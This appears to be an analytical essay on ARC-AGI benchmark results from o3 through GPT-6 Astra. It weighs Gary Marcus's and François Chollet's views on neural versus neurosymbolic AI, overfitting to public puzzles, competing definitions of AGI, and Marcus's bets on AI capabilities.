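The 54% score relied on a harness, software that the company Poetiq built around Google's model to refine its answers. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle without the harness, which raised the cost to $31. The scores from June onward are on ARC Prize's results page. Less powerful models also improved, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B reached 42.4% in August 2026.

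None of this changes what o3 could do in April 2025, and Marcus's claim that o3 hadn't solved out-of-distribution generalization still stands. But people who took o3's failure as evidence that neural networks can't handle new combinations of rules must also count a score of 95.8% on the same test as evidence against that view. Marcus said explicitly in December that he was not ruling out AGI, but he attributed o3's limits to a weakness of neural networks in general.

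Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, objects that later models keep passing the examples Marcus uses to show what AI can't do. ARC-AGI-2 fits this pattern, since Marcus had called the passage with Chollet's forecast the most important part of the December report. Such examples may still have described the earlier models fairly, and a model can pass all the old ones and fail the next. But each time a later model passes one, it becomes harder to treat a new failure as a sign of a lasting limit.

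One could defend Marcus's view of neural networks against the new scores by arguing either that the labs had extended their models' training to cover problems like those in ARC-AGI-2, or that the models succeeded because they were no longer purely neural.

### Did practice produce the new scores?

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that models had begun to overfit to ARC-AGI-2 as well as ARC-AGI-1, citing Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of ARC's colour code.

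A model can adapt what it learns from the public puzzles to the hidden ones if the two sets are similar enough. ARC-AGI-2 may be especially open to this because ARC Prize matched the difficulty of its public and hidden sets to make their scores comparable. Labs also have a reason to train models for the test, since four of them reported ARC scores when they released models in 2025.

Specialised systems give some idea of what practice can do. NVARC reached 24% in the 2025 competition at $0.20 per puzzle. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters and no general pretraining, scored 8%, more than the released o3. Both scores are far below 95%, but the systems had small budgets, so their scores don't show the most that practice could achieve.

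ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model solves at least 95% of the 120 public evaluation puzzles at its highest setting and scores 90.4% on the hidden, semi-private set. People find the two sets equally hard, so familiarity with the public puzzles may have helped the model. But each set has only 120 puzzles, so a gap this small could also be chance. It is within the ten points that ARC Prize allows before it calls a result overfit.

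Changing the test's format is a harsher check of generalization. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3. Less than two months later, GPT-6 nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 as well.

Practice probably explains some of the rise on ARC-AGI-2, but nobody has measured how much. The models also had to apply what they learned to puzzles with different rules. Chollet and colleagues describe how reviewers looked for any two puzzles that a single program could solve, so that the final set would not overlap. Solving such puzzles takes more than memory, but it still falls short of the reliable work Marcus was asking for on problems that a developer could not have anticipated.

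### Did symbols do the work?

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, published in July 2025, Marcus had already suggested another explanation for the progress of reasoning models. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit symbols like those in algebra and computer programs. The equation y = 3x + 2 gives the right answer for any x, including values nobody has tried. Marcus thinks neural networks lack this kind of generality and need symbols to supply it.

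The released o3 can write a program in the language Python, run it and use the result. Marcus argued that this makes it neurosymbolic, and quoted Chollet as agreeing about systems of this type. He gave several pieces of evidence that symbolic tools help:

- Researchers at Apple had asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, without writing code. The models broke down at eight rings. Another group got much better results by letting models such as o3 use code.
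- In Marcus's own informal trials, o3 could build crossword grids with code, while ChatGPT without it filled them with words that don't exist.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general benchmark, xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 showed a large gain from tools. The gains from more training alone were shrinking.

Marcus's examples are good evidence that neural networks do better when they can use a programming language. Some prominent researchers dispute the wider programme. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, as saying that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake".

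Code tools do much less to explain success on ARC. A program can apply a rule to a grid without errors, but the model has to work out the rule before it can write the program. Marcus says that the system writing the code depends heavily on similarity to its training examples and often produces faulty code for unfamiliar problems. So if a model writes a correct program for a puzzle with a new rule, its neural network has done what he says such networks do badly. Chollet also thought that o3-preview had worked out its procedures in ordinary language and could not run them. If so, code tools played no part in the December score.

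Marcus also uses the term "neurosymbolic" broadly. He counts a model as borrowing from symbolic AI if it searches through several solutions and combines the results, or if it was trained on data generated by rule-based programs. By that definition, most leading models are at least partly neurosymbolic. The claim that pure neural networks generalize badly could therefore be true without helping much to predict what these models will fail at.

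Marcus did not present code tools as a complete answer. He wrote that he wasn't convinced anyone had found the right way to combine networks and symbols, and that o3 was still better at some tasks than others. He also suspected that companies were doing more symbolic work than they admitted. Chollet and colleagues expected AI companies to eventually build refinement methods like Poetiq's into their own services. An outside tester sees only the answers such a service returns, so they can't tell from GPT-6.2's 95.8% score how much the network did alone.

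## Whether a high ARC-AGI score is evidence of AGI

A model could score 100% on every version of ARC-AGI, without practice or writing any code, and still make up facts or fail to follow the plot of a film. Marcus, Chollet and Brenden Lake all warned against reading too much into the test. In the postmortem, Marcus wrote that passing was at most necessary for AGI and certainly not sufficient, and he quoted Chollet's statement that ARC is "not an acid test for AGI".

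If passing ARC-AGI is necessary for AGI, a system that fails is not an AGI, but one that passes still might not be. Passing is sufficient only if nothing short of an AGI could pass. That seems doubtful, since solving the puzzles doesn't even require language. The Tiny Recursive Model, which can't answer a question in English, beat the released o3 on ARC-AGI-2.

Whether an AGI would have to pass the test depends on the pass mark. ARC Prize's human testers averaged 60% on ARC-AGI-2, so a system with the abilities of an average person would score about 60%. AGI would need to score 90% only if it had to match people who are well above average at puzzles.

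### How much a pass counts

A pass can be evidence of AGI without being proof. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely lesser systems are to pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of 100 new models is an AGI and is sure to pass, while each of the other 99 passes with probability q. Before the test, the odds that any given model is the AGI are 1 to 99. On average, the AGI and 99q of the lesser systems pass, so the odds for a model that passes are 1 to 99q. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by 1/q.

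| Chance that a lesser system passes (q) | A pass multiplies the odds by | Chance of AGI after a pass, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 17% |
| 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 81% | 1.2 | 1.2% |

The q in the last row comes from real scores. ARC Prize lists ARC-AGI-1 scores for 37 models dated from 9 June to 20 November 2026, and 30 of them reached at least 87.5%, o3-preview's best result. One of the 30, Qwen3.8-27B, fails more than half of ARC-AGI-2. If none of the 30 is an AGI, a score of 87.5% is now almost no evidence that a model is one.

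In December 2024, no other general-purpose model had come close to o3-preview's score. A system short of AGI therefore seemed much less likely to reach it than it does now, and it was reasonable to take the result as some evidence of AGI. But o3-preview had been trained on 300 ARC puzzles, which would make even a system short of AGI more likely to pass. Marcus's complaint about the training was therefore also a reason to think the score was weaker evidence of AGI than it looked.

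### Who called o3 AGI

Few people said outright in December 2024 that o3 was AGI. Kevin Roose of the New York Times joked that OpenAI had announced AGI on the day his vacation started. According to Marcus, both Chollet and someone at OpenAI made clear after the livestream that o3 wasn't AGI.

On the day OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote, "I think it is AGI, seriously," in a Marginal Revolution blog post titled *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* He told readers to ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks as "blah blah blah" and said of AGI, "I know it when I see it." His claim was about the released o3 and didn't rest on any ARC score.

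Cowen explained his reasoning in Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025). He thought that human experts struggled to match o3's answers to questions such as why Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, or why early works by the painter David Burliuk cost more than late ones. He wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans, pretty much across the board". He conceded that o3 made mistakes and that quite simple questions could trick it, and added, "I don't mind if you don't want to call it AGI." In July he was still arguing that AGI existed "by the original definition", according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), although he expected human institutions to slow its economic effects.

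Cowen's examples are some evidence that o3 could discuss many subjects well. But he chose the questions and graded the answers himself, and the questions rewarded wide reading, a great strength of language models. Within a week, ARC Prize had shown that ordinary people did far better than o3 on ARC-AGI-2. That result is hard to reconcile with his "pretty much across the board", but it doesn't contradict his narrower claim about a vast array of topics.

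In *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, Marcus objected that Cowen had ignored every existing definition of AGI and hadn't explained why o3 met his bar when earlier models didn't. Marcus also cited Colin Fraser, another sceptic, who found that o3 got only about 87% of a set of addition problems right. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), said he didn't know whether o3 was AGI but thought "Jagged AGI" was a credible description, because o3 was superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. Marcus replied that this was what he had predicted.

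### What the definitions ask for

Other people can't check Cowen's standard, since it depends on what he expected and what he saw. Marcus's 2022 essay *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, and at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. ARC tests flexibility on one kind of problem and provides little evidence about reliability elsewhere.

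Marcus also co-wrote a paper that defines AGI more exactly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching a well-educated adult in both the range of mental abilities and skill at them. The paper scores ten abilities worth 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%, with nothing for storing new long-term memories. ARC falls mainly under on-the-spot reasoning, which also includes deduction, planning and understanding other people's minds, so a perfect ARC score could account for only part of the 10% for that ability.

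A high ARC score is stronger evidence of AGI under the definition ARC's makers use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The puzzles test how well a system picks up something new, but they sample a very small part of "any skill".

OpenAI's charter, as Information Age notes, defines AGI differently, as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition without learning as efficiently as people do, and a system that excels at puzzles might be useless in most jobs.

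### The bets

In his 2022 letter, Marcus also listed five things that he thought AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- understand a film
- understand a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check

Marcus offered Musk $100,000 if AI managed three of the five tasks. In June 2024 he added that a single system had to do all three.

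On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dropped cooking, since they wanted no physical tasks, and kept the other four. They added six more:

- write obituaries and short biographies of New York Times quality without making anything up
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
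- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries

Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%. The same page lists a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030.

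On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. He repeated the next day that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. But he is one of the two bettors, and the panel of judges doesn't have to decide until after the end of 2027. Under the terms, a task counts if AI could feasibly do it at modest cost, for instance with a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it.

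### Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the December 2024 dispute resumed over a new test, ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan how to win.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with it, for about $19,000.

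ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra did not fully do. But the standard harness discards the model's reasoning, a handicap that human players don't have because they remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The second harness, which keeps the reasoning, seems at least as fair for comparing the model with people.

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public to see how quickly people learn the games. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by the players who completed that level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize admitted that it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. Astra met the "as efficiently as a human" part of ARC Prize's definition, at least on these games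 and when efficiency is measured in actions.

At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that in March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. His September post didn't mention that test.

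ARC Prize called Astra a step change but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", since the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is messier. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test measures one specific part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it. He said he would bet that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, but he didn't name one. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had spent three hours supervising an AI while it moved his playlists to Spotify, but the AI was GPT-5.6, an older model.

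In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that reports suggested "a genuine advance" but that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI. He suspected that Astra would have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks and do best on tasks where a computer can check the answers. He called the take very tentative.

Astra's notes pleased Marcus most. In one game, the model wrote itself a short plan to extend one coloured mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. Marcus had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now built them.

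The notes support Marcus's view that explicit symbols help with unfamiliar problems, but they are weaker support for his view of neural networks. ARC Prize describes the notation as a shorthand that Astra made up while playing. Unless OpenAI has built in a symbolic component it hasn't disclosed, a neural network worked out the rules of a new game and invented the symbols to record them. Marcus had long doubted that networks could reliably work out such rules. He called how robust this ability is the key question, and near-perfect scores on unpublished games are a good start towards answering it.

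Other models soon caught up, and by 20 November ARC Prize listed six models from three companies with scores above 96% on ARC-AGI-3. It is more plausible that systems short of AGI can pass this test than that several companies built AGI within eleven weeks.

### Did the sceptics move the goalposts?

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, argues that Marcus helped write a definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

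Forrester has the order wrong, since the bet came ten months before the definition. Marcus's statements about ARC have also stayed the same. In December 2024 he said that passing it was not sufficient for AGI and that o3 would do best where developers can generate practice problems. In September 2026 he said nearly the same about Astra, after it got a far better result on a harder test. He didn't raise his standard for ARC after Astra met it, though those who find him stubborn can fairly ask what would change his mind.

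Forrester is right about the tasks, though. Marcus and Brundage drew them from two earlier lists, one for AGI and one for intelligence on a par with leading humans. The second list probably comes from Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, a 2024 reply to Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any one human. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the ten tasks suit ordinary adults, two need experts and four would challenge the most capable people alive. Brundage would still lose the bet if a system did only the six ordinary and expert tasks.

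The bar rose from three of five tasks in 2022 to eight of ten in 2024, before most of the progress in question. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, but seven successes would not show that it had not. Marcus chose the harder standard when he measured Astra against the 2024 list. Roytburg blurs the two standards further by presenting an Oscar-calibre screenplay as something a well-educated adult can write.

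Chollet said in 2024 that passing ARC would not amount to AGI, and ARC Prize repeated this for ARC-AGI-3 before any model had come close to solving it. His criterion for AGI was based on tasks that ordinary people find easy. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself, which few ordinary people find easy. These tests could still be useful, but if ARC Prize cited failures on them as evidence against AGI, it would be using a stricter standard than Chollet's in 2024.

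### What would count against Marcus

Marcus claims that AGI has not arrived, and he has said a good deal more than Cowen or Huang about what would count against his view. He has named three such results: one system completing three of the 2022 tasks, AI completing eight of the ten tasks in the bet, or a score of 100% on the scale he co-authored. *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, as quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, added a nearer-term test by predicting that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025.

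His list doesn't include an ARC score, which is consistent with his view of the test. But if a low score is evidence against AGI, a high score must be at least slight evidence for it. That evidence gets weaker as more systems short of AGI pass the test.

Marcus's theory of why models fail is harder to test, because he can blame the neural network when a model fails on a new kind of problem and credit the symbols when it succeeds with code or notes. To make the theory testable, he would have to say in advance what a network can't do without symbolic help, and what counts as help. One could take away Astra's notes and see whether it still solved new games. But Astra also reasons in written steps, so Marcus would first have to decide whether those count as symbols.
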